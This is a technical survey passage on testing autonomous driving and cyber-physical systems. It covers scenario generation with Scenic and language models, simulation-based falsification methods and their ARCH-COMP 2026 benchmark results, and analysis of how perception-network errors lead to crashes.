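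They tested the new version on a robot vacuum cleaner in a simulated room with a dining table, chairs, a couch and scattered toys. Scenic 2 could not have placed the robot under a table, because their boxes overlap when seen from above. The requirement was that the robot clean more than a third of the floor within five minutes:

eventually[0,300] (coverage > 1/3).

A robot that cleans 40% of the floor scores about +0.07, and one that never starts scores about −0.33, so standing still does not satisfy this requirement. Vin and colleagues ran 25 simulations at each of six toy counts, from 0 to 16. The average robustness value fell as the number of toys increased, and 11 of the 25 runs with 16 toys (44%) violated the requirement. With so few runs, the failure rate is only a rough estimate, and it applies to these randomly generated rooms, not to people's homes. But each of the 11 failed runs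 is a counterexample that the developers can replay.

### Scenarios from crash reports, driving data and language models

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and people tend to write the ones they already have in mind. Crash reports can supply others. *ScenicRules* (2026) condensed each collision report to one paragraph and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn it into a Scenic program. The model received a few worked examples and a description of how Scenic programs are built. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and typically needed only minor corrections by a person. For everyday situations such as lane changes, ScenicRules instead uses an ordinary program that generates the Scenic code from the user's choice of map, road users and manoeuvres.

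Some crash reports contain a sketch as well as text. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that reads both, using GPT-4o mini and an extended version of Scenic.

Recorded driving is another source. According to *CrashAgent* (2025), collections of crash videos show only the view from the front of a car and lack road maps and vehicle trajectories. Researchers have therefore taken fully annotated recordings, such as nuScenes and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and altered the trajectories to make collisions more likely. The altered trajectories may be ones that no driver would follow. One method, KING, reduces this risk by modelling how vehicles can move, though a physically possible manoeuvre can still be implausible.

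*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measurement of automatic scenario writing. It uses 123 scenario descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, US crash and pre-crash data, and the test suite of the driving simulator CARLA. A language model first breaks each description into parts: the road layout, the ego car's behaviour, each other object, and the starting and ending conditions. It then generates code for one part at a time, using the code written so far, three similar code examples and relevant pages of Scenic's documentation. The paper compares this method with two earlier approaches.

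| Method | Programs that compiled | Framework accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic, one part at a time | 76.42% | 58.17% |
| Assembling stored pieces of code | 30.08% | 11.03% |
| Generating the whole program at once | 16.26% | 10.86% |

Generating code in parts helps, but 29 of the 123 programs still did not compile. Those failures are obvious, but a program that compiles and puts the turning car in the wrong lane is more troublesome, because the simulator will run it and report results for a situation nobody meant to test. Gao and colleagues therefore measure semantic accuracy separately. Someone who knows the intended situation still has to check the generated scenes before relying on the results.

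### Situations that the program leaves out

A search can only test situations that the scenario can generate. The left-turn program never generates a pedestrian, a turning driver who cuts in at less than 15 metres, or a stopped car that moves off, so no number of runs would expose a failure that depends on one of these. The results would not reveal the gap either, because a situation that never arises produces no failures, just like one that the system handles well.

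Some exclusions are necessary, because without them a search reports collisions that no car could avoid. But the people who write the scenarios may share the assumptions of the people who wrote the software. If Uber's engineers had written a Scenic program that placed pedestrians only at crosswalks, no number of simulations would have produced a crossing like the one in the fatal Tempe crash.

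## Searching simulations for a run that breaks the requirement

Given a description of the environment and a requirement that a computer can score, a program can search for a violation. It simulates one situation, reads the robustness value, uses that value to choose the next situation, and stops when the value drops below zero. Search methods differ mainly in what they keep from earlier runs, which ranges from nothing to a model of the whole system.

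### Falsification as minimisation

Let *x*₀ be the starting state, *u* the input signal over time, and *M*(*x*₀, *u*) the simulated run. Falsification then becomes the problem

minimise ρ(φ, *M*(*x*₀, *u*)) over all permitted *x*₀ and *u*,

where ρ is the robustness value of the requirement φ. The search doesn't have to reach the true minimum, because any negative value is a counterexample.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explain that ρ is generally neither smooth nor convex, because its definition nests minimum and maximum operations and the simulator is complicated. Moving downhill from an arbitrary starting point therefore may not lead to the lowest value, as it would inside a bowl. For example, suppose a car drives between two posts with a steering input *s* from −1 to 1. It clears the left post by 1 + 0.9*s* metres and the right post by 1 − 1.2*s* metres. The value of ρ for "touch neither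 post" is the smaller of the two margins.

| *s* | Left margin | Right margin | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The value peaks at a sharp corner at *s* = 0, where the nearer post changes from left to right, and falls toward both ends. A search that starts at −0.5 and only moves downhill therefore ends at −1, with a value of 0.1, and misses the collision on the right.

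Each evaluation also requires a full simulation, and some industrially important models take hours to simulate once (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). At two hours each, 1,500 simulations would take 125 days. A black-box simulator returns only the value, not its slope, so estimating the slope with respect to each of ten inputs would take ten more simulations.

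### Random sampling and simulated annealing

Uniform random sampling chooses each input without using earlier results. If a fraction *p* of the permitted inputs violates the requirement, it needs 1/*p* simulations on average to find a violation. It is a sensible first choice when simulations take little compute and can run in parallel. It doesn't use the robustness value to choose inputs, so a misleading value can't steer the search away from violations.

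Halton sampling also ignores the results, but it spreads the samples more evenly, without the clumps and gaps of random sampling. It repeatedly divides each dimension's range into equal parts, using a different prime number of parts for each dimension. The first four values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 in the first dimension and 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9 in the second. The even spread helps an engineer survey a scenario with a few parameters. With many parameters, the early points line up in patterns and the advantage disappears.

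Simulated annealing keeps only one earlier run, its current position. It tries a random change to the input and always accepts an improvement. According to Corso and colleagues, it accepts a worse input with probability exp(−β × increase). If the value rises from 10 to 12 and β is 0.5, the probability is e⁻¹, or 37%. Later in the search, with β at 5, it is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Accepting worse inputs early lets the search escape local minima such as the one at the left post. The method suits fast simulations with many inputs and several local minima, but it discards most of the information from earlier runs.

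### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over situations and shifts it towards the dangerous ones. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current distribution.
2. Simulate them and compute their robustness values.
3. Keep the situations with the lowest values.
4. Fit a new distribution to those situations and return to step 1.

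Suppose the braking car from the first section always starts braking 28 metres from the obstacle. The search varies the car's speed *v* and the deceleration *a* that the road surface allows. The robustness value is the distance left when the car stops, 28 − *v*²/(2*a*). The search draws its first batch from normal distributions, with mean 15 and standard deviation 2 for speed, and mean 7 and standard deviation 1 for deceleration.

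| Run | Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Value (m) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 7.5 | 16.7 | |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 9.3 | |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 9.9 | |
| 4 | 18 | 7 | 4.9 | yes |
| 5 | 16 | 5.5 | 4.7 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | 6.5 | 16.9 | |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | 14.0 | |
| 8 | 17 | 6 | 3.9 | yes |

The three kept runs have an average speed of 17 m/s and an average deceleration of about 6.2 m/s², with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. These numbers define the next distribution. A car travelling at 18 m/s on a surface that allows a deceleration of 5.5 m/s² would need 29.5 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. Draws with a speed at least that high and a deceleration at least that low make up about 0.4% of the first distribution and about 1.6% of the second.

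After one round, the spread for speed has more than halved. If the best runs lie in a local minimum that contains no failures, later batches may never leave it, so users choose larger batches or keep the spread above a set minimum. The method works well when an engineer can run whole batches in parallel and wants many failures from one region. The final distribution can also help estimate a failure rate, as a later section explains. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* extends the method to disturbances chosen one after another.

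CMA-ES, an evolutionary method common in falsification tools, also refits a distribution after each batch. It tracks how the inputs vary together, so it could learn that high speed is dangerous mainly on slippery roads.

### Bayesian optimisation and models of the plant

Bayesian optimisation uses every earlier run to fit a surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness value of any untried input and the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition rule then picks the next input, for example the one with the lowest prediction minus twice the uncertainty. Suppose the surrogate predicts 3 ± 0.5 for input A and 6 ± 4 for input B. Their scores are 2 and −2, so the method simulates B, although its predicted value is higher. If the simulation gives 7, the surrogate's uncertainty near B falls, and the method may choose A next.

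This calculation takes far longer than drawing a random number, so it is worthwhile when each simulation takes minutes or hours and there are only a few inputs. The Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar values, which is false where the robustness value jumps. Part-X, a method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, therefore divides the input space into regions and fits a separate surrogate in each.

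Other tools learn a model of the plant's behaviour, not only of the score. ARIsTEO simulates the original system once and fits a simple, fast model that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. It searches this model for a violation and, if it finds one, checks it on the original system. If the original doesn't fail, ARIsTEO refits the model with the new data and searches again. FReaK fits a linear model in transformed variables, computes the model's reachable set, and solves for the input with the lowest robustness value.

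FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine that models the plant and reuses it for several requirements. To learn the machine, it has to restrict each input to a few levels, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100. These methods work well when a simple model can imitate the plant reasonably well. If it can't, the tool uses its simulations to rule out inputs that break the requirement in the model but not in the plant.

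### Choosing disturbances one step at a time

Some tests consist of a sequence of disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movement or the sensor noise at each step. With three options at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. Many of these sequences start the same way, so tree search extends promising partial runs. If the simulator can save and restore its state, the search doesn't have to simulate the opening seconds again for every branch.

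Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, a rule that picks the next disturbance from the current situation. Corso and colleagues consider it better suited to long runs and to simulators that have their own randomness. Many of these algorithms only require a simulator that can restart and step forward, but they may need many simulations, and their training can be fragile.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely failure. The search usually uses tree search or reinforcement learning. It scores each run by adding up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, and penalises any run that ends without a failure. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a crash with one movement of probability 0.01 or with three movements of probability 0.1 each. The totals are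 −4.6 and −6.9, so the single movement scores higher, and it is ten times as likely as the three together. The method is useful when plain falsification keeps returning crashes that require absurd behaviour, but somebody first has to supply the probabilities.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, the competition that also tests reachability tools, has a separate falsification category. In 2026, each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The main measures are how many attempts found a violation and how many simulations the successful attempts needed. The organisers re-ran most of the submitted inputs to confirm the violations. The competition does not compare running times because the teams used their own computers.

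Most of the tools build on one of two older MATLAB toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, which connect a simulator, a robustness monitor and an optimiser. ARIsTEO and ATheNA extend S-TaLiRo, and Ψ-TaLiRo is its Python version. ATheNA runs simulated annealing on a mixture of the robustness value and a score its developers write by hand for each requirement. ForeSee, based on Breach, uses tree search to choose which part of the formula to work on, so it doesn't have to compare signals with different units. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs.

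The benchmarks include a car with an automatic transmission (AT), a fuel controller, five cars following one another (CC), a pacemaker and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. All tools had to use the same input format. The table gives the mean number of simulations in successful attempts for selected requirements, with the number of successful attempts in brackets if it was below ten.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
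|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | none | none | none | 31 | 473 (8) | 1 | 1,132 (5) |
| AT2: engine-speed limit | 19 | 22 | 83 | 21 | 52 (7) | 1 | 14 |
| AT51: no brief use of first gear | 21 | 14 | 86 | 41 | 34 | 36 | 10 |
| AT6b: speed limit if the engine turns slowly | 472 | 982 (4) | 294 (9) | 53 | 252 | 317 (9) | 782 (6) |
| CC5: spacing between cars | 37 | 33 | 92 | 5 | 52 | 251 (7) | 32 |
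| NN: magnet settles in position | 277 | 129 | 53 | no result | 127 | 158 | 76 |

Khandait and colleagues decline to name a best tool, and the table supports that decision. CRLFal did best on AT6b and CC5, GLLMPro on the two simple limits, and ATheNA on NN. ATheNA's hand-written scores came from reverse-engineering each model, and the simulation counts do not include that work. The averages also leave out failed attempts, which makes a tool that fails on hard cases look better than it is. Ψ-TaLiRo shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on a model, and its figures date from 2025.

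Random sampling was competitive on several requirements. Under a second set of rules that let teams choose their own input format, it needed 7.6 simulations on average to violate AT2. Only Part-X needed fewer, at 6.7. Part-X also estimated that between 9% and 18% of inputs violate AT2, and at that rate random sampling would need 6 to 11 simulations on average. For AT1, Part-X's upper bound on the share of violating inputs was 0.07%, and none of 15,000 random simulations violated the requirement. An optimiser therefore has much more room to improve on random sampling for AT1 than for AT2.

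The Part-X bounds are not always reliable. With free input formats, Part-X gave 0 as both the lower and upper bound on the share of inputs that violate CCx, another spacing requirement, even though it found violations in nine of ten attempts.

The input format sometimes mattered more than the search method. Under the free rules, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. Under the fixed format, it found one in every attempt, after 21 simulations on average. The fixed format makes the throttle and brake jump, which probably causes brief gear changes more often than a smooth curve does. A team that finds no violations should therefore try another format before replacing the optimiser.

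### Benchmarks with neural networks

Most of these benchmarks contain no neural network. In NN, a network controls the position of a levitating magnet. In SC, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, controls a steam condenser. The SB models are themselves trained to imitate recorded signals.

No 2026 entrant violated the SC requirement that the pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds. This does not show that the controller is safe, because FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, violated the requirement in all ten attempts in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. No tool that reported a result violated SB2 either, and only one tool violated SB1, in three of ten attempts. CC4 is a spacing requirement on the chain of cars, which has no network. Random sampling did not violate it under either set of rules, but CRLFal did in eight of ten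 attempts.

In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared ordinary controllers with neural networks on the same three plants, using eight requirements. They ran S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing, making 30 attempts of up to 300 iterations each. S-TaLiRo found violations in an average of 26.25 of the 30 attempts with ordinary controllers and 18.25 with neural networks. On the steam condenser, the search took an average of 0.2 seconds with the ordinary controller and 59 to 86 seconds with four kinds of trained network.

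Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that neural networks make falsification less effective. However, a better controller would also produce fewer violations, and their experiment does not separate these explanations. To do so, they would need controllers with a known number of faults, or an independent estimate of how much of the input space leads to a violation.

### A language model as the search method

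In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced LLM-Falsifier, which asks a language model for one input at a time, simulates it and adds the result to the next prompt. The prompt contains:

- the requirement's formula, such as "speed at most 120 for the first 20 seconds";
- the name, range and time of each input value, such as "throttle at 0 seconds, 0 to 100";
- the last ten inputs with their robustness values;
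- the output signals at several times in each of those runs;
- the moment that determined each robustness value, and the signals at that moment.

For the AT1 run that peaked just below 120, the last item would give the model the speed at 20 seconds, which was 119.6. A conventional optimiser would receive only the value 0.42, not the signal or moment that produced it.

The main experiment used GPT-5 mini with free input formats and at most 100 simulations per attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared its results with those in Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. It found a violation of six of them on the first simulation in every attempt: AT1, AT2, CC1, CC2, F16 and NNx, a second requirement on the magnet.

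| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best 2025 tool | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 1.0 | 4.8 | none |
| AT6b | 4.7 | 6.2 | 251 |
| CCx | 9.0 | 111 | 338 (7) |
| CC4 | 59 (5) | 177 | none |
| AT51 | none | 8.7 | 923 (1) |
| NN | 97 (1) | 2.0 | 39 |
| SC | none | 45 | none |

FReaK was the best 2025 tool in all of these rows. Including the 2026 entrants would change one of the 14 first places, because CRLFal needed 4.5 simulations on CC5 and LLM-Falsifier needed 17.1.

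LLM-Falsifier did much worse than random sampling on NN. It also found no violations of AT51 or AT54, which both concern brief gear changes. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the gear signal, whose whole-number values keep the robustness value at fixed levels. The input format and the limit of 100 simulations probably also contributed. GLLMPro, which also uses a language model, found violations of both requirements in every attempt under the fixed format, averaging 36 and 161 simulations.

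To see which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers tested four versions of it on a cheaper model, GPT-5 nano. The barest version gave only numbered inputs, their ranges and past robustness values. On AT1, it needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed once in ten attempts. Adding the names and the formula reduced the average to 1.4. On AT6b, output signals helped more, and the full prompt raised the number of successes from five to ten and cut the average from 60 simulations to 9. The full prompt did worse on CC5, where it succeeded seven times and took 29 simulations on average, while the barest prompt succeeded every time and took 12.

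A search that needs few simulations can still be slow. On the transmission benchmark, GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per iteration, so the 3.3 iterations needed for AT6a took roughly four and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 74 simulations, so it would finish sooner if each simulation took less than about 3.6 seconds. The researchers recommend their method for expensive simulators and say it works best when signal names have physical meaning. They spent about $100 on the language models for the whole evaluation.

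### Whether familiarity with the benchmarks explains the result

The competition's models and requirements have been public for years, so the language models' training data may include them, perhaps with descriptions of inputs that violate the requirements. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not report a test for this, but their ablations provide some evidence.

With the bare prompt, GPT-5 nano also easily violated four of the six requirements that GPT-5 mini violated immediately, needing an average of 1.0 simulations for NNx, 1.5 for AT2, 2.6 for CC2 and 3.3 for F16. That prompt contained no signal names and no formula, so the model had little to identify the benchmark by, although the input ranges could have been a clue. Its success probably owes more to language models' tendency to propose simple inputs, such as every value at its maximum, which happen to violate these requirements. Uniform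 random sampling almost never produces such inputs.

AT1 depends much more on the names, which is consistent with either recall or ordinary reasoning about cars. The reasoning is short, though, and anyone who reads the requirement could do it. An open-source model given the same task wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." The failures on AT51 and AT54 are also evidence against simple recall of known answers, since those requirements are just as public.

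Familiarity could still have helped with the harder transmission requirements, such as AT6b, where the car has to reach a high speed while the engine turns slowly. Researchers could test this with unpublished plants, or by altering the known ones so that the published violations no longer work. The automatically generated SB benchmarks would be a reasonable start, but LLM-Falsifier has no published results on them.

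The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. An engineer could test AT1 with four simulations, holding the throttle and the brake each at zero or full. The simulation with full throttle and no brake violates the requirement. If this kind of test also works on the other easy benchmarks, finding a violation on the first simulation is little evidence of the language model's ability to search.

### Signs that a search is failing

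If dozens of different inputs produce the same robustness value, the optimiser gets no guidance on which inputs to try next. Whole-number signals such as gears cause this, and so do differences in scale between signals, as in AT6b, where the larger engine speed values mask changes in car speed. Plotting the robustness value against each input will usually reveal the cause. The engineer can then rescale the signals, search on one part of the formula at a time, or use a hand-written score that rewards progress towards a violation, as ATheNA does.

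A search can also return the same failure repeatedly. A hundred collisions at nearly the same speed and position may all come from one fault, while the rest of the scenario remains almost untested. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called star discrepancy that detects such clustering. It compares the share of samples in each region with the region's share of the search space. If 80% of the samples lie in a box that fills 10% of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.7, where 0 would mean even coverage. Engineers can restart the search elsewhere, exclude the explored region, or fix the fault and search again.

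Finally, the search may do no better than random sampling with the same input format and number of simulations. On AT6b, Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded in six of its ten attempts, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. An optimiser can improve little when random sampling already finds violations quickly. If both methods find nothing, violations may be very rare or absent, or the robustness value and input format may guide the search too poorly. One way to tell is to plant a known fault in the program, such as a braking command that arrives two seconds late, and check whether the search finds it.

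## Finding the network errors that make the whole system fail

Most of a perception network's errors do no harm, because the surrounding code compensates for them or nothing is close enough to hit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. A tracker, which is code that keeps track of objects between images, drops the stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The car crashes if the misses reach 14 in a row. Scattered misses have no effect, so the detector's error rate alone is not a good measure of the system's safety.

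Lists of adversarial images, which are altered to make a network misread them, are also a poor measure of system safety. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three published attacks on four object detectors inside complete driving systems. According to a summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), attacks that cause more than 70% misdetection can still fail to affect the system. The tracker example suggests one reason. If a detector misses each image independently with probability 0.7, the chance that it misses all 14 images in a given set is 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.7%.

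### Comparing a perfect network with one that is always wrong

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use the surrounding system to decide which network errors are worth looking for. Their method has five steps:

1. Replace the network with one that is always right, simulate many situations, and record the set *U*⁺ in which the system meets its requirement.
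2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong, which gives the set *U*⁻.
3. Take the situations that are in *U*⁺ but not in *U*⁻. This is the region of uncertainty, where the system is safe if the network is right and unsafe if it is wrong.
4. Search this region for images that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the original system, with the real network, in those situations and keep the runs that violate the requirement.

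The first two steps need no images, because the idealised network returns either the simulator's record of whether there is a car ahead or the opposite of that record. The search therefore covers only a few numbers, such as speed and distance. Step 1 also finds situations that are unsafe even with perfect perception, where engineers need to change something other than the network.

Step 5 is necessary because the region shows only that constant errors are dangerous, and the real network may correct itself in time. If a candidate is harmless, the tool updates the region and searches again. The simulations can use any of the optimisation methods in the previous section.

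### The emergency-braking example

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car that approaches a stationary one. The starting speed ranges from 0 to 40 mph and the starting distance from 0 to 60 metres, and the distance must always stay above zero. A radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier, AlexNet, which decides whether the picture contains a car. If AlexNet detects a car, the system goes into a warning mode and brakes automatically if the danger continues.

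The classifier matters only beyond 30 metres, so the researchers compared the two idealised versions there and obtained a region of uncertainty. They then generated pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran AlexNet on 1,000 of these pictures and interpolated between the answers to predict the rest. AlexNet did better with cars at either side of the road than with cars in the middle.

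One situation in the region was a start at 25 mph and 40 metres, a distance that corresponds to 0.2 on the picture scale. At a brightness of 0.2, the interpolation predicted that AlexNet would miss a car with a sideways position between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers generated the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) and ran the full simulation, which ended in a collision. The table lists this and other results from the experiment.

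| Starting speed | Starting distance | Classifier | Robustness value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Misses the car | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Misses the car | −23.86 | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Detects the car | 9.09 | Safe |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Misses the car | −24.38 | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Detects the car | 12.41 | Safe |
| 24 mph | 35 m | Misses the car | 7.40 | Safe |
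| 25 mph | 45 m | Misses the car | 7.67 | Safe |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Misses the car | 9.93 | Safe |

Within each pair at 27 and 31 mph, only the other car's sideways position in the picture differs. That changes the classifier's answer, so the miss causes the crash. In the last three rows, the classifier also misses the car, but the system stops in time. Whether a miss is harmful doesn't depend on speed and distance in any obvious way. At 25 mph, a miss is harmful from 40 metres and harmless from 45, but at 24 mph a miss is harmless even from 35 metres.

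The robustness value is the smallest distance in metres. A value of −24.60 presumably means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle and 24.6 metres beyond it, so the size of a negative value does not indicate how severe a real crash would be.

A second classifier, Inception-v3, failed to detect a car 4.88 metres away. This error did not affect safety, because the system does not use the classifier at that distance. Starting from there, the approaching car crashes at any speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with a perfect classifier.

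The researchers also tested a braking system that must stop for cows using only a camera, with no radar to compensate for a missed cow. Its network was right on 95% of the validation images. They varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, then simulated some of the cases that the network got wrong. Most of these simulations ended in a collision.

### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

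A standard adversarial attack searches for the smallest change δ to an image *x* that makes the network *F* mislabel *x* + δ. One common method uses δ = ε · sign(∇*L*), where *L* measures the network's error. It moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases that error. The result often looks like the original image with faint noise that a camera on the road would be unlikely to record by chance.

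In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue for changing the scene instead. Let *a* be a point in the semantic feature space, such as (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) above, and let γ(*a*) be the picture of the scene it describes. Semantic adversarial analysis looks for an *a* such that *F* is wrong about γ(*a*), and gives priority to errors that make the whole system violate its requirement. In the braking example, *a* is three numbers, and the correct label is known because the program that drew the picture placed the car in the scene.

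They don't dismiss pixel attacks, but an engineer who wants to prevent ordinary crashes should first look for errors that ordinary scenes can cause.

The braking experiment used lattice sampling to cover the space evenly. The *i*-th of *m* points is (*i*/*m*, {*i*α}, {*i*β}), where α and β are irrational and the braces keep only the part after the decimal point. This found the isolated Inception-v3 error in the middle of a cluster of correct answers. But 1,000 points in three dimensions give only about ten per dimension, so the search can miss a small pocket of errors. The interpolation can also be wrong. In 300 test pictures, it disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7% and with Inception-v3 on 17.3%.

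### When the idealised networks mislead the search

The method assumes that the perfect and always-wrong networks bound the real network's behaviour. In the 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues write only that they expect *U*⁺ to contain *U*⁻. Even if it does, intermittent errors can cause failures that neither idealised network produces.

For example, suppose a car is heading straight for a post and must be at least 1.5 metres to one side to miss it. At each of the last four steps, a network chooses which side to pass on, and the program moves the car half a metre that way. The left is the better choice, but both sides are clear. The car ends up 2 metres to the left if the network is always right and 2 metres to the right if it is always wrong, so it misses the post in both cases. If the network is right twice and wrong twice, the car returns to the centre and hits the post. This situation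 lies in both *U*⁺ and *U*⁻, so the method excludes it from the search.

The fatal Uber crash involved a similar problem. The software discarded the woman's past positions when its label for her changed, which would not have happened if the label had stayed the same, even if it was wrong.

Engineers can avoid this by skipping step 2 and searching all of *U*⁺, which Dreossi and colleagues allow. The search is then larger, and the final simulation must feed the network a new image at every step so that errors can alternate. The assumption affects only which failures the method misses, because any counterexample it reports comes from a run with the real network.

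"Always wrong" also has a clear meaning only for a yes-or-no classifier. If a network estimates a distance, an engineer has to decide how wrong the idealised version should be and in which direction. The direction matters because an overestimate and an underestimate can have opposite effects on braking.

Another assumption is that the generated pictures resemble real ones. The researchers used one desert background and three kinds of change, and did not compare the results with photographs, so AlexNet's difficulty with cars in the middle of the road might come partly from how the pictures were made. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that safety evaluation may not need photorealistic images if the simulation reproduces the key features and probabilities of perception errors. That could be enough to estimate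 a failure rate, but finding the scenes a particular network misreads requires images that are realistic in whatever respects affect its output.

### Estimating the harm from recorded errors

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how much braking each perception error would demand in two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. If an object ahead moves at a constant speed, the deceleration needed to avoid it is

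*a* = Δ*v*² / (2(*R* − Δ*v* · *t*)),

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car closing at 10 metres per second on an object 20 metres ahead needs to brake at 2.9 metres per second squared. If the detector misses the object until it is 13 metres away, the figure rises to 5.

They class a missed object as critical if the demand reaches 4 metres per second squared at any moment. A phantom, meaning a detected object that does not exist, is critical if braking for it would reduce speed by at least 2.5 metres per second. They report that 65% to 93% of errors fall below these thresholds. Their counts for phantoms on Argoverse 2 give a higher share, about 98% or more.

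Not all of the remaining errors are dangerous. On nuScenes, a detector called BEVFusion missed 3,865 cars, and 919 of these misses counted as critical. But the calculation of which misses are critical ignores lanes, and across the three detection systems tested, about 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the vehicle's path. If that share holds for BEVFusion, only about 2% of the cars it missed were both critical and in the vehicle's path.

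Error counts can also rank systems wrongly. CenterPoint produced more phantom cars on nuScenes than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but braking for them would have reduced speed by about a third less in total, because AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer. This analysis cannot show whether an error would lead to a crash, because no driving program reacts to the errors. Kaul and colleagues recommend using it to select cases to examine, not to replace closed-loop tests.

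### Injecting errors into the closed loop

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) measured crashes directly. Their simulated car has to cross a street where other traffic has the right of way. In some runs, a module alters the information that perception passes to the control program, for example by deleting a vehicle or delaying the data. They compared 9,661 runs with this module on to 8,695 with it off.

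The module multiplied the odds of a crash by 3.09. Their regression figures imply that the car crashed in about 1.3% of the ordinary runs and 4% of the others. The effect varied widely between errors:

| Injected error | Crash odds relative to ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Missed or phantom vehicle, first car | 6.09 |
| Missed or phantom vehicle, third car | 0.24 |
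| Positions rotated 25° to the right | 7.23 |
| Positions rotated 25° to the left | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Data delayed by 0.29 s | 0.65 (not significant) |
| Data delayed by 0.58 s | 3.00 |

Errors about the third car made a crash less likely, probably because of the traffic's timing in this scenario. A wrong answer can therefore be safer than a right one, which is further evidence that an always-wrong network is not necessarily the worst case. All the runs used one intersection and a simplified control program, so the ratios could be very different elsewhere.

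For errors that last a whole run, the module made a random draw at the start, which turned the error on with an average probability of about 18%. Most of these runs therefore contained no error, so the odds ratios probably understate the effect of an error that does occur.

The average smallest gap between vehicles was 8.62 metres in ordinary runs and 1.73 metres less in the runs set up for lasting errors, but only 18% of those runs had an error. If the rest matched the ordinary runs, the errors would have to shrink the average gap by about 9.5 metres, more than the original 8.62. Something besides the errors must therefore have differed between the two sets of runs. The crash figures look less affected, since the odds of a crash did not change significantly when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%.

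### Crashes with objects that the network detected

Better detection alone may not prevent most crashes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined planners trained on perception and driving together. Depending on the planner, 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected, and 71% to 85% involved one that it had. An object counted as detected if the planner placed its centre within 2 metres of the true position, so perception errors may still have caused some of the collisions with detected objects. In others, the planner could have wrongly predicted the object's movement or chosen a poor path, and a search for missed objects would not find those errors.

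*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that gains on standard detection benchmarks may not carry over to safety-oriented measures. For example, overestimating the distance to a truck ahead is more dangerous than underestimating it by the same amount. Extra training that gave more weight to the dangerous errors reduced the collision rate of end-to-end driving models.

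## Using VerifAI on a system with a learned component

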